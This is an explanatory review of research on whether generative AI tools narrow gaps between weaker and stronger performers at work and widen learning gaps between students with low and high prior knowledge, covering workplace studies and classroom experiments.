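# Does generative AI widen or narrow learning gaps between students with high and low prior knowledge?

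## What it means for AI to widen or narrow a gap

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code or images in reply to a request in ordinary language. The best-known example is ChatGPT, a chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. Students took it up quickly. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) cites figures that people of college age send nearly half of ChatGPT's messages, and that more than a quarter of those messages concern learning. Schools and universities want to know whether such tools help students learn and which students benefit, since a tool that helps everyone may still leave the weaker half of a class further behind if it helps the stronger half more.

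Economists collected the first evidence on who benefits from generative AI. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) found that an AI assistant raised the output of customer-support agents by 14 percent on average, and that of novices and low-skilled agents by 34 percent. Most of the workplace studies that followed found a similar pattern. This narrowing of the gap between weaker and stronger performers is called levelling. Education researchers then asked whether the same was true of learning, and some found the reverse. *AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting, 2024) concluded that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, help students who know more and harm those who know less, and it contrasted this with the effect in workplaces.

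Both findings can be true at once. To see how, one needs a few terms and a line of arithmetic.

### Performance with the AI and without it

Psychologists have long distinguished performance from learning. In *Learning Versus Performance*, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) define performance as what an observer can measure during practice or just after it, and learning as the relatively permanent changes that let a person remember the material and use it elsewhere. Learning can occur with little improvement in performance. In a 1930 experiment, rats that found no food in a maze showed little sign of progress for ten days, but when food appeared on the eleventh day, their errors fell almost at once to the level of rats that had found food there all along. Performance can also improve quickly without producing as much lasting learning. People who practise the same thing over and over improve fast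 during the session, but those who space out their practice usually remember more.

*Assisted performance* is how well a person does a task while AI is available. *Unaided performance* is how well they do afterwards without it, and this is the measure of learning. Assisted performance may be all that matters at work, where an employer can keep the AI available permanently, but a student sits the exam without it. Kathleen Walker and Mihaela Vorvoreanu's 2025 review for Microsoft, *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom*, starts from the premise that speed and ease matter more in an office than in a classroom, where some struggle is part of learning. The OECD's *Digital Education Outlook* (2026) warns that students who hand tasks to AI without pedagogical guidance perform better but learn little.

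*Prior knowledge* is what a student knows about the subject before the study begins. *Domain-specific prior knowledge and learning* (Simonsmeier, Flaig and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the knowledge in a person's long-term memory when learning begins. Researchers usually measure it with a pre-test. For example, in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) gave 179 students at a Texas university a 15-question exam on machine learning and language models, and classed those with at least eight correct answers as advanced and the rest as novices. School grades, admission tests and years of schooling are less precise measures because they reflect a student's general academic background rather than knowledge of the subject. The *learning gap* is the difference in average unaided test scores between students with high and low prior knowledge.

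Learning gaps exist before AI is introduced, and ordinary teaching can widen or narrow them. Educational psychologists call widening the Matthew effect and narrowing the compensation effect. Simonsmeier and colleagues pooled 8,776 results and found that students who are ahead on the pre-test tend to be ahead on the final test, with a correlation of 0.53 (where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The correlation between prior knowledge and the amount a student gained was close to zero on average but varied widely, with likely values from about −0.69 to 0.62. Brod (2021), in *Toward an understanding of when prior knowledge helps or hinders learning*, takes this to mean that the students who know most at the start of a class will probably know most at the end, but that their head start does not determine how much they learn. A gap that grew over a term with ChatGPT might therefore have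 grown anyway, so judging ChatGPT's effect requires knowing what would have happened without it.

### Effects and averages

Researchers usually measure a tool's effect with a randomized experiment. They randomly assign people either to a *treatment group*, which gets the tool, or to a *control group*, which does not. If the groups are large enough, they should not differ systematically in any other way, so the difference in their later scores is the effect of the tool. *Identifying and Implementing Educational Practices Supported By Rigorous Evidence* (2003), a guide from the Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the US Department of Education, illustrates why a control group is needed. Children in a family literacy programme called Even Start made good progress on a vocabulary test, but children in the control group improved just as much, so comparing only the Even Start children's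 scores before and after would have wrongly credited the programme with their progress.

Contractor and Reyes ran an experiment of this type with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont. For each time slot, they randomly chose one of two computer rooms to allow AI. Students had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it. In the AI rooms, ChatGPT (GPT-4o) was open in a browser tab, and an essay by a student who used it counts as assisted performance. All students then took a test without help, and another about a week later. On the first test, students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the control group, which averaged 56.3 percent. About 70 percent of the students with access used AI, so this difference measures the effect of having access, which is slightly different from the effect of using it.

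Seven points may mean more on a hard test than on an easy one, so to compare results across tests, researchers divide the difference by the *standard deviation* (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. The 7.2 points equal 0.28 SD, so one SD on that test was about 26 points. In *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions*, Kraft (2020) reports that a gain of 0.23 SD moves a student from the 50th percentile, the middle of the ranking, to the 59th, and that 141 large trials in the United States and Britain produced an average effect of only 0.06 SD. An effect of 0.28 SD is large by comparison, though Kraft also notes that tests which researchers write themselves and give right after the lesson tend to show larger effects than broad standardized tests.

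An average effect does not show whether a gap has changed. In one of Kraft's examples, free school breakfasts raise mathematics scores by 0.09 SD, which is 11 percent of the difference between Black and White students in the United States. If every child gains 0.09 SD, that difference stays the same. A gap changes when the treatment affects the groups differently, which statisticians call a *heterogeneous treatment effect*. *Understanding Variation in Treatment Effects in Education Impact Evaluations* (Schochet, Puma and Deke, 2014) distinguishes analyses that group people by characteristics measured before the intervention from those that group them by what happened afterwards. A pre-test is in the first category and is safe to use because the AI cannot have influenced it.

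### The arithmetic of a gap

Suppose that without AI the high group averages H₀ and the low group L₀, and that with AI they average H₁ and L₁. The gap goes from H₀ − L₀ to H₁ − L₁. Subtract the old gap from the new one, rearrange, and the result is (H₁ − H₀) − (L₁ − L₀), or in words:

**change in the gap = effect on the high group − effect on the low group**

The same rule holds in real results. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) had 1,174 adults in Argentina answer an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem, some of them with an assistant running GPT-4.1. AI raised the scores of the more educated by 0.834 SD and those of the less educated by 1.242 SD. The less educated therefore gained 0.408 SD more, which matches, within rounding, the fall in the gap from 0.548 SD to 0.139 SD.

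A gap narrows when the weak gain more than the strong, or when the strong lose more than the weak. In the published version of the customer-support study, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) report that the most skilled agents became slightly faster but the quality of their work slipped a little, so the two ends of the workforce moved closer together on quality. A gap can also widen when everyone gains. Ceci and Papierno (2005), in *The rhetoric and reality of gap closing*, pointed out that many programmes raise the scores of disadvantaged children but still widen the gap once schools offer them to everybody, because advantaged children gain more.

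A group can benefit even when its scores don't change, if they would otherwise have fallen. *Verified, not generated* (2026) describes a university course in which half the students received AI-generated study materials that a tutor had checked. These students scored about as well as before, while the rest did worse. The materials prevented a decline mainly among the weakest students.

The numbers in this example are invented. Two groups of students, one with low prior knowledge and one with high, take a test marked out of 100. Some students in each group use AI and the rest don't. Later, everyone takes an equally difficult test without AI, and the students who never used it get the same scores as on the first test.

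| | Low prior knowledge | High prior knowledge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI (both tests) | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| With AI at hand | 75 | 85 | 10 |
| Later unaided test, after working with AI | 38 | 74 | 36 |

While students can use the AI, it raises the low group's scores by 35 points and the high group's by 15, so the gap shrinks by 20. On the later unaided test, the low group loses 2 points and the high group gains 4, so the gap grows by 6. The AI therefore narrows the gap in assisted performance but widens the learning gap. Two researchers could correctly report opposite effects if one measured only assisted performance and the other gave only the later test.

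The choice of scale also matters. In the invented example, the high group started at 70 and could gain at most 30 points, while the low group could gain 60. Some researchers adjust for this by dividing each gain by the largest gain possible and call the result a *normalized gain*. The weaker students gained 35 of their 60 possible points, or 58 percent, and the stronger students gained 15 of 30, or 50 percent. The low group's advantage is more than two to one in points but almost disappears in normalized gain. Simonsmeier and colleagues regard neither scale as the right one. A student who goes from 0 to 50 percent has the same normalized gain as one who goes from 80 to 90, despite having learned five times as much.

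### Whose gap?

"Weaker" and "stronger" also mean different things in different studies. In the customer-support study, everyone held the same job, and the weaker agents were those with less experience or lower skill. Cruces and colleagues object that employers had already sorted these workers by hiring them. Coworkers tend to have similar levels of education, so a narrower gap among them is poor evidence about the gap between people who left school at eighteen and people who went to university.

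Their own experiment examines that gap. They classed participants as highly educated if they had completed more than half of a university or other post-secondary programme, and they deliberately chose a task that required no specialist knowledge. Education level in their study therefore represents general abilities such as reading, reasoning and writing, not knowledge of a subject.

Lehmann and colleagues, by contrast, compared students who knew more and less of one subject, programming. People who rank high by schooling can rank low by knowledge of a subject. Contractor and Reyes chose blockchain, carbon capture and gene editing as topics because most of their undergraduates knew little about them, though these students stand near the top of the population in years of schooling. A single study can also group separate characteristics together. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related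 advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026), an experiment with 318 university students, reports larger benefits for those "from higher-ranked universities or with stronger prior knowledge". Results about colleagues or schooling can suggest what to expect for the learning gap, but only a comparison by knowledge of the subject bears on it directly.

Some expect AI to narrow gaps because it supplies what weaker performers lack, so they have the most to gain. Others expect it to widen gaps because students must already know something of the subject to question the AI well, catch its errors and resist letting it do the exercise for them. Still others think the outcome depends on the design of the tool and the teaching around it, such as whether an expert checks the AI's output before students see it or whether the tutor holds back full answers. In Anand and Idan's experiment, participants who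 had rated themselves beforehand as more skilled at prompting the AI and checking its answers gained more. Gains were not related to prior knowledge or grades, so the results don't fit neatly into any of these positions.

Most of the experiments behind all three positions used models much weaker than those of late 2026. The homework that Lehmann and colleagues studied dates from the spring of 2023, when students had GPT-3.5. Its successor, GPT-4, lost the lead on a composite index of model ability in February 2024, and the lead changed hands 17 times between then and July 2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. It is unclear which way this biases the older results, because a better model makes fewer mistakes that a beginner might believe but also does the beginner's homework more completely. Cruces and colleagues cite theoretical work by Benzell and Myers in which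 inequality need not move steadily in one direction as AI improves. An effect measured with GPT-3.5 may therefore not hold for other models, so the model's name should appear next to the result wherever the study reports it.

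## The case for levelling: evidence from work

Earlier computers mostly helped people who were already ahead. Brynjolfsson and colleagues recount that software took over tasks that could be written as explicit rules, such as bookkeeping, and raised demand for people who could program or analyse data, which added to wage inequality in the United States. Economists' finding that weaker workers gained most from generative AI seemed to break with that history. In *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, Lichtinger uses the term "great equalizer" narrative for the resulting view that AI improves the performance of the weakest workers and leaves that of the strongest roughly unchanged.

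The case for levelling began with four studies that economists and management researchers first reported in 2023 and 2024. They cover customer support, professional writing, management consulting and software development.

### Customer support

The company that Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied sells business software to small firms in the United States, and most of its support agents work in the Philippines. The agents answer technical questions in text chats that last about 40 minutes, and they spend most of that time finding out what is wrong. The AI assistant ran on GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT. The assistant's developer trained it further on past support chats, labelled by how well they had gone, and gave extra weight to top performers' chats. The assistant showed agents links to technical documents and suggested replies, which they could send, edit or ignore.

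The company introduced the assistant mainly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21, a few agents at a time, because only two people could train them. Agents in the same team therefore started in different months, and the economists could compare the change in each agent's output with the change among colleagues who did not have the assistant yet. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, is less reliable than a randomized experiment because managers chose who went first. The agents who got access were already solving 2.0 problems an hour, against 1.7 for those who never got it. The company had also run a small randomized pilot, with similar results, but the economists had no data on its control group and compared its participants with other agents instead.

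The data cover 5,172 agents, of whom 1,636 used the assistant. On average, access raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 0.30, or 15 percent. To measure skill, the economists ranked agents every month on speed, share of problems solved and customer satisfaction, then averaged these ranks over three months. Agents in the lowest fifth of this index solved 0.5 more problems an hour, a gain of 36 percent, while those in the highest fifth showed no significant change. The gap therefore narrowed in absolute terms as well as in percentages. The gains were also larger for less experienced agents, at 0.7 problems an hour for those in their first month and nothing for those with more than a year in the job. New agents who had the assistant from the start reached 2.5 problems an hour after two months, a level that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach.

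Ranking people by past performance can make it look as if levelling has happened when it hasn't. Some agents rank in the lowest fifth because of a bad spell and will recover with or without AI, while some at the top had a lucky spell and will fall back. This is called *regression to the mean*. Averaging performance over three months reduces the problem. The economists also plotted the output of low-, middle- and high-skill agents before and after they got the assistant. Output rose in all three groups, whereas it should have fallen in the high-skill group if luck had produced the result.

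All of these figures describe agents working with the assistant running. Occasionally it failed, for anything from a few minutes to a few hours. On 10 September 2020, an engineer's test crashed the system, and the share of chats without suggestions rose from the usual 30 to 40 percent to almost 100. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the largest outages to study how agents worked without help. During these outages, agents who had used the assistant for a month were not much faster than before they got it, but those who had used it for three months were. The estimates for outages as a whole correspond to chats 15 to 25 percent shorter. The improvement appeared among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had mostly ignored them.

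The outages provide the study's only evidence of how agents performed without the AI, and they suggest that agents had learned something they could use alone. They are much weaker evidence about the gap. The economists divided the outage results by how closely agents followed the AI, not by skill. Weak and strong agents followed it at similar rates, so this division doesn't show which group learned more. The economists could measure only how long a chat took, not whether the agent solved the problem. The estimated time savings were also larger with the assistant off than with it on (10 to 15 percent), which is odd if the assistant was helping. The economists note that outages were rare, which makes the estimates noisy, and that customers may have brought different problems at those times.

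### Writing, consulting and programming

*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports a randomized experiment that Noy and Zhang ran in early 2023 with 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers, data analysts and managers. Each did two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes from their own line of work, such as a press release or a delicate email. Between the tasks, half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and could use it on the second task. The other half signed up for an unrelated text editor, so that both groups had the same inconvenience. Experienced professionals graded the work from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used AI.

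People with access to ChatGPT took 40 percent less time than the control group, and their grades were 0.45 SD higher. The grade on the first task measured skill. In the control group, grades on the first and second tasks had a correlation of 0.41, about the same as the correlation between two graders marking the same piece (0.44). With ChatGPT, the correlation between tasks fell to 0.14. People with low first grades gained one to two points, while people with high first grades got the same grades as before. Both groups saved about ten minutes. Regression to the mean cannot explain this, because it would have affected the control group just as much.

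Noy and Zhang's findings on how people worked matter more for education. A third of the participants with access said they had handed in ChatGPT's first answer unedited. Those who edited spent an average of 3.3 minutes on the task after pasting in the text, and the time they spent was unrelated to their grade. Their work scored no higher than raw ChatGPT output that the researchers had included among the pieces for grading. Grades converged largely because many participants were submitting ChatGPT's work.

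The third study, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy that hires about 1 percent of applicants. The results first appeared in a working paper in September 2023. The consultants did one task without AI and were then randomly assigned to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short course on how to use it. About half then planned the launch of a new shoe in 18 steps, from brainstorming to a press release, and AI raised the quality of their work by 32 percent on average. The other half worked on a business case designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. On this case, 84 percent of the consultants without AI found the right answer, compared with 71 percent of those with GPT-4 and 60 percent of those who had also taken the course.

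The levelling result comes from the shoe tasks. In the version that Cruces and colleagues quote, consultants who had scored in the lower half on the first task improved by about 43 percent with AI, and those in the upper half by about 17 percent. The published chart compares each half's score with AI to its own earlier score on a different task, not to the scores of similarly skilled consultants without AI. The percentages therefore don't isolate the effect of AI on each half, though people often cite them as if they did, and regression to the mean could account for part of the difference. In the article's regressions, a consultant who scored one point higher on the first task scored only about 0.17 points higher on the second, which suggests that this part might be large. However, two-thirds of these consultants had AI, so levelling may itself explain some of the weak relationship between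 the two scores.

AI also did not make the quality of the consultants' work more equal overall, which fits poorly with the claim of levelling. The standard deviation of quality was 0.45 points on a ten-point scale among consultants without AI. With AI it was 0.61, or 0.52 for those who had taken the course. Consultants who started behind may still have caught up with those who started ahead, while something new, such as differences in skill at working with GPT-4, widened the spread.

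In the fourth study, Kevin Zheyuan Cui and colleagues analysed three randomized trials in which 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large company did their ordinary jobs with or without an AI coding assistant. According to Imas's running review of the research, *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, developers who used the assistant completed 26 percent more pull requests (sets of changes submitted for colleagues to approve). Junior and less experienced developers gained more. The share of builds that succeeded (a build turns the code into a working program) fell by 5.5 percentage points, so some of the extra output may have been trial and error. Here "weaker" means newer to the job, a looser measure than the performance scores in the other three studies.

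### What researchers have found since

The closest later test of the customer-support result comes from Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, report an experiment in which the company randomly gave 2,895 of 5,940 fairly new support agents an assistant based on its Qwen models. For four weeks in early 2024, the assistant suggested what a customer's problem was and how to solve it. The researchers divided agents into fifths by their average customer rating, on a scale of one to five, in the four weeks before the trial. They then compared agents with and without the assistant within each fifth, which accounts for regression to the mean.

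The average rating rose by only 0.04 points. Ratings rose by 0.81 points for the lowest fifth of agents, but the gains shrank steadily across the higher fifths, and ratings for the highest fifth fell by 0.28. The gap between the top and bottom fifths therefore narrowed by 1.09 points, and about a quarter of that came from the fall in the top fifth's ratings.

| People and task | AI | Average effect | Weaker performers | Stronger performers |
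|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,172 customer-support agents | Assistant built on GPT-3 | 15% more problems solved per hour | 36% more | No significant change |
| 453 professionals, writing | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Grades up 0.45 SD, 40% less time | Higher grades, less time | Same grades, less time |
| 385 consultants, planning a product launch | GPT-4 | Quality up 32% | Up about 43% on own earlier score | Up about 17% on own earlier score |
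| 4,867 software developers | Coding assistant | 26% more pull requests | Larger gain | Smaller gain |
| 5,940 support agents at Alibaba | Assistant based on Qwen | Ratings up 0.04 points out of 5 | Up 0.81 | Down 0.28 |

Ni and colleagues also checked whether customers came back within three days with the same problem. The assistant made no significant difference to this for the lower four-fifths of agents. Customers liked the weakest agents much better with the assistant, so the levelling was large in ratings but absent, or nearly so, in whether problems stayed solved. The researchers point out that company rules fixed what agents could offer, so a better diagnosis and a smoother message could improve the conversation without changing the outcome.

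It is less clear why the best agents got worse. They used the assistant least, in 18 percent of chats against 39 percent for the weakest agents, and the quality of its suggestions seems to have been the same for both groups. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted how the best agents handled several customers at once. When these agents used it, they spent more time in other chats and took longer to reply, though the statistical evidence that they spent more time in other chats is weak. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had found a smaller decline among the most skilled agents in their study.

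Reviews support levelling as the usual result at work but do not estimate its size. Coupé and Wu (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, pooled the early studies and found an average gain of 17 percent, which is consistent with either a narrower or a wider gap between workers. Imas, whose review runs to March 2026, examines the studies individually and finds that the effect is usually equalizing. At Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, for example, a coding assistant raised the output of junior programmers but had no significant effect on that of senior ones. Imas also finds notable exceptions, such as a trial among Kenyan entrepreneurs in which the stronger businesses gained and the weaker ones lost.

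Imas cautions that experiments don't reflect who chooses to use AI, because experimenters usually give people the tool and often show them how to use it. Outside experiments, people in better-paid jobs use AI more, and managers use it almost twice as much as front-line staff. Even if AI helps weaker workers most when everyone has it, it could still widen the gap if stronger workers are more likely to use it.

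### Why weaker workers might gain more

Brynjolfsson and colleagues favour the explanation that the AI passes on the habits of the best workers. Good support agents know things they may never have put into words. For instance, they ask more questions before offering a solution, so they avoid spending time on the wrong problem. A model trained on their chats picks up these patterns and suggests questions to colleagues who would not have thought of them. A colleague who sends a suggested question and sees the customer respond well may ask it unprompted next time. The best agents learn little from the model because its suggestions are based on what they already do.

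The messages of weak and strong agents became more similar with the assistant, which fits this account. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the economists scored their similarity at 0.55 before the assistant arrived and 0.61 among agents who had it. Weak agents had changed their writing more than strong agents. The economists call the similarity scores only suggestive, and they are weak evidence because agents with the assistant were often sending text that it had written. The outage results also fit, since only agents who had tried out the suggestions worked faster when the assistant was down.

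If a chatbot did the same for students, those with low prior knowledge would learn how strong students tackle problems, and the learning gap would narrow and stay narrower in an exam. But the support agents had two advantages that a student may lack. They could tell from a customer's reply within minutes whether a suggestion had worked, and they saw the same kinds of problem repeatedly, with half of all chats about payroll, taxes or account access. A student who asks ChatGPT for help with an exercise may do only one of that type, and may copy the answer without trying the method.

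Another explanation, from Cruces and colleagues, is that AI supplies a skill the weaker worker lacks. A good reply to a customer or a boss takes several abilities, such as understanding the problem, reasoning about it and writing clearly, and a person's weakest ability limits the quality of the reply. They call this limit a binding constraint. AI loosens it, and the person who was most held back improves most. In the customer-support study, the assistant made everyone's English more fluent but helped agents in the Philippines more than those in the United States. It also helped agents more with problems they knew less about. Among problems that were equally common overall, it cut the time by 15 percent for the types an agent had met least often and by 10 percent for those the agent had met most. This is the closest any of the workplace results comes to a comparison by prior knowledge.

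This explanation predicts that AI would narrow the gap between students only while they are using it. The homework of weak and strong students would look more alike, as the professionals' writing did in Noy and Zhang's experiment, but the weak students would still lack the skill in the exam and might have practised it less. The prediction changes if the missing skill is not the one the course teaches. A biology student who reads English poorly could use AI to simplify the textbook, learn more biology, and retain that knowledge without the AI.

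Strong workers may also have less room to improve on the researchers' measure. If ChatGPT writes a press release worth five points out of seven, someone who would have earned three gains two points by submitting it, while someone who would have earned five gains none. Noy and Zhang found that strong writers still benefited by finishing sooner. The consultants averaged 4.4 out of 10 without AI, which left more room to improve, and the upper half improved as well.

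On this account, how much AI levels students' performance would depend on the difficulty of the task and the quality of the AI. Everyone would score close to full marks on an easy assignment, but strong students would still do better on a harder one. Better models would lift more students to the same level, but only while they were using the models. Separately, a low maximum score can distort the statistics, even on tests taken without AI.

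To explain the losses among the best support agents, Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the assistant may distract them or tempt them to accept an adequate reply when they could have written a better one. If able students did the same with their coursework, the learning gap would narrow because they learned less, which schools would not want.

### Trained workers with the tool at hand

Except during the outages, every result from the four original studies and from Alibaba measures performance with AI assistance. So does a study by Choi and Schwarcz that Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite as further support. Choi and Schwarcz gave law students AI to use in exams, and the weakest students improved enormously while the strongest did worse. But the marks reflect what the students could do with AI, not how much law they had learned.

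The people in these studies also differ much less from one another than pupils in an ordinary class may. Cruces and colleagues make this objection about education, and it also applies to knowledge of the job. In this research, "low-skilled" means below average among people who can already do the work. The consultants had all passed the same demanding selection process. Noy and Zhang's participants had degrees and experience in the occupation whose tasks they were doing. Alibaba's weakest agents had been hired for the job, had worked in it for about four months on average, and had standard procedures to look up.

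Someone who knows the work can tell, at least roughly, when the AI is wrong. Ni and colleagues compared the problem the assistant diagnosed with the one the agent recorded at the end of the chat. Agents in the lowest fifth used the assistant's suggestions in 40 percent of chats where the two matched and in 37 percent where they did not. For the highest fifth, the figures were 20 and 16 percent. The weakest agents were therefore almost as selective as the best, though neither group was very selective. A student who is new to a subject has much less to go on when judging an answer, so the gap in this ability between that student and a well-prepared classmate could be far wider than the gap between the weakest and best Alibaba agents.

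## The case for widening: experiments with students

In experiments that test students without the AI, those who had access to it earlier usually score slightly higher on average. Contractor and Reyes compared their own results with 22 estimates from 13 randomized experiments, and the overall average effect was 0.18 SD. The case for widening is that students who were already ahead get most of this gain.

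The main evidence comes from Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting, who divided students by pre-test scores, and from Contractor and Reyes, who divided them by admission-test scores and grades.

### Copied homework

Lehmann and colleagues began with the homework of 113 graduate students in programming courses at a Dutch university. They scored how closely each piece of submitted code resembled a solution written by ChatGPT, from 0 (no resemblance) to 1 (a complete match). They compared each student's grade on a question with that student's other grades and with other students' grades on the same question. In their 2024 results, handing in a solution written entirely by ChatGPT raised the grade on that question by 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each such solution on an earlier question lowered the grade by 0.018, so ten of them would cancel the benefit.

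This comparison cannot show that copying caused the later losses, because students who are falling behind may copy more. So the researchers used ChatGPT's outages as a natural experiment. The outages had nothing to do with the course, and during them students handed in code that looked less like ChatGPT's. An outage therefore changed how much students used ChatGPT without changing how able or busy they were. When the researchers counted only the changes in use caused by outages, the loss per earlier solution grew to 0.06, and the immediate benefit was no longer distinguishable from zero.

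The outages strengthen the claim that copying harms learning, but they don't show which students it harms. The students could also use ChatGPT while earning these grades, and the average grade was 0.95 out of 1, which left little room for differences. Lehmann and colleagues moved to the laboratory to keep AI out of the tests and measure how well people could program beforehand.

### Forty-five minutes of Python

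They ran two laboratory experiments in June 2024 with students at a public German university. Subjects first had 20 minutes to answer 20 programming questions in a pre-test. They then had 45 minutes to work through 24 exercises on the basics of the programming language Python. Each exercise came with an example and an explanation of a concept, such as the if-statement. Subjects then took a post-test of 20 questions that matched those in the pre-test. During the lesson, about half of the subjects could chat with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which could solve every exercise when given its full text. Subjects earned ten euros plus one euro for each post-test question they solved, so they had a reason to learn the material and not just finish the exercises.

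The researchers wanted beginners, so they excluded anyone who solved a final post-test question that the lesson had not covered, since this suggested earlier experience. That left 107 subjects in one experiment and 69 in the other.

The experiments differed only in whether subjects could copy and paste, and this difference came about by accident. In the larger experiment, the laboratory's computers blocked copy and paste, so subjects who wanted the chatbot to solve an exercise had to retype it. Several typed a shortened or garbled version and got a wrong answer. The researchers then repeated the experiment with copy and paste switched on. The average number of messages per person rose from 4.5 to 7.5, and the share of messages asking for a complete solution rose from 42 to 64 percent. Requests for complete solutions therefore rose from about two per person to nearly five, while requests for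 explanations did not increase.

When subjects could copy and paste, those with AI solved 18.0 exercises during the lesson, compared with 14.3 in the control group. They also answered more post-test questions correctly (8.8 against 6.8), but they had already been ahead on the pre-test (3.7 against 2.6). In their March 2025 revision, Lehmann and colleagues conclude that access to AI had no significant effect on average learning in either experiment.

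The average combines opposite results for two kinds of use. *Substitutive use* means having the AI do the work, for example by asking it for the solution to an exercise. *Complementary use* means using it to support one's own work, for example by asking it to explain a concept. The 2024 version reports that, among subjects who had solved the same number of exercises, each request for a solution was associated with about 0.3 fewer questions solved on the post-test, and each request for an explanation with about 0.25 more. In the experiment with copy and paste, subjects sent 42 percent of their requests for solutions before trying the exercise themselves. Two wrote afterwards that they had learned nothing because they had relied on ChatGPT too much.

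Subjects chose what to ask, so those who were already struggling may have asked for more solutions. The comparison between the two experiments is better evidence, since subjects had no say in whether they could paste. For the same number of exercises, those who could paste solved about 1.4 fewer post-test questions than those who couldn't. Most of this difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for what subjects had asked. However, they ran the experiments one after the other and did not assign subjects to them at random.

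### Who gained and who did not

Lehmann and colleagues split their laboratory subjects at the median pre-test score. Access to AI raised post-test scores by about 2.57 questions for subjects above the median, but by only 0.04 questions for those below it. The difference between these two effects (the *interaction*) was 2.53 questions. If AI affected both groups equally, chance would produce a difference at least this large in about 3 percent of such experiments (p = 0.028).

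AI widened the learning gap by about 0.6 standard deviations, based on post-test standard deviations of 4.2 and 4.4 questions in the two control groups. That would be a very large effect for a 45-minute lesson, and estimates from samples this small are often too high.

Nobody lost anything by this measure. The claim that AI harms weaker students comes from a separate estimate of AI's effect on what Lehmann and colleagues call understanding, which is the post-test score with the number of exercises solved during the lesson held constant. For example, if two subjects with the same pre-test score each solve 15 exercises, one with AI and one without, and the one with AI then solves fewer questions on the post-test, that person took less from each exercise. On this second measure, the low group lost 0.95 questions and the high group gained about 0.66 (p = 0.034 for the difference).

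| Effect of access to AI, in post-test questions | Low prior knowledge | High prior knowledge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | +0.04 | +2.57 | 2.53 |
| With exercises solved held constant ("understanding") | −0.95 | +0.66 | 1.61 |
| Remainder, from solving more exercises | +0.99 | +1.91 | 0.92 |

The last row is the first minus the second. Weaker subjects completed more exercises with AI, which raised their post-test scores by about one question, but they learned less from each exercise, which lowered their scores by about the same amount. Stronger subjects also completed more exercises and learned slightly more from each. A teacher who saw only the test results would conclude that AI had done nothing for the weaker students. In a course with a fixed set of exercises, however, they could not make up for shallower learning by doing more exercises, and they might well end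 up behind. The estimate of −0.95 is open to doubt because AI changes how many exercises people solve, and holding that number constant can distort the comparison.

Subjects also needed little knowledge to count as having "high prior knowledge." They solved only about three of the 20 pre-test questions on average, and the researchers note that someone with no experience can work out the first four. In the experiment with copy and paste, 80 percent of subjects said they had never used Python, so many of those above the median must have been complete beginners. The division may reflect how quickly people see how code works at least as much as whether they already knew some Python.

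The 2024 version of the paper reached the opposite conclusion. It reported that in the experiment with copy and paste, students without Python experience gained from AI, while those with experience seemed to lose, though chance could explain the loss. That version measured learning as the post-test score minus the pre-test score and set the dividing line between the two groups at four pre-test questions. The direction of the result evidently depends on how one analyses the data. Stanford's catalogue entry for the paper, *ai meets classroom when do large language models harm learning*, still prints the 2024 abstract, in which beginners gain more from AI, below a summary in which AI harms them.

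One finding in the 2024 version does support widening. Among the 38 subjects who had AI and could paste, each request for an explanation was associated with a post-test score 0.62 questions higher for those who had programmed before in any language. For those who had not, the increase was 0.19 questions, which was indistinguishable from zero. Subjects with programming experience also seemed to ask for explanations more often. Complete beginners may therefore benefit less from AI even when they use it as recommended.

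### Unrestricted ChatGPT at a selective college

Contractor and Reyes tested conditions closer to ordinary coursework. They gave their undergraduates ChatGPT without restrictions and told them to study as they normally would for a college assignment. The control group could search the web and use the library's website. Everyone received a short introductory text. The immediate test had five multiple-choice questions. A week later, 204 of the 211 students returned to answer ten new questions and write another essay, both without AI.

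In the July 2026 version of the paper, students with access to AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on the immediate test, or 0.27 SD (another version gives 7.2 points). The estimated effect was 0.40 SD for students who used AI because they had access. A week later, students with access were still 5.1 points ahead of the control group, which averaged 49.5 percent. This lead was smaller in points but again equal to 0.27 SD, because scores on the later, longer test varied less.

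Part of the immediate gain may come from cheating rather than learning. In the control group, about 5 percent of students were caught by proctors breaking the rules on the test that followed or admitted to it. The rate was 12.6 percentage points higher among students who had been allowed AI. Contractor and Reyes calculate that cheating could explain at most about a third of the gain.

Students with the weakest academic records gained almost nothing. In the lowest quarter by SAT score (the SAT is a US admission test), the effect on the immediate test was 0.06 SD. The effect did not rise steadily with SAT score but was largest in the third quarter, just above the middle, at 0.40 SD. When students were grouped by college grades, the effect was 0.05 SD in the lowest quarter and between 0.19 and 0.29 SD in the other three. On these figures, one session with AI widened the gap between the lowest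 and third SAT quarters by 0.34 SD. These estimates are rough because each quarter had only about 53 students, and Contractor and Reyes say only that AI "may widen gaps relative to the lowest-ability students".

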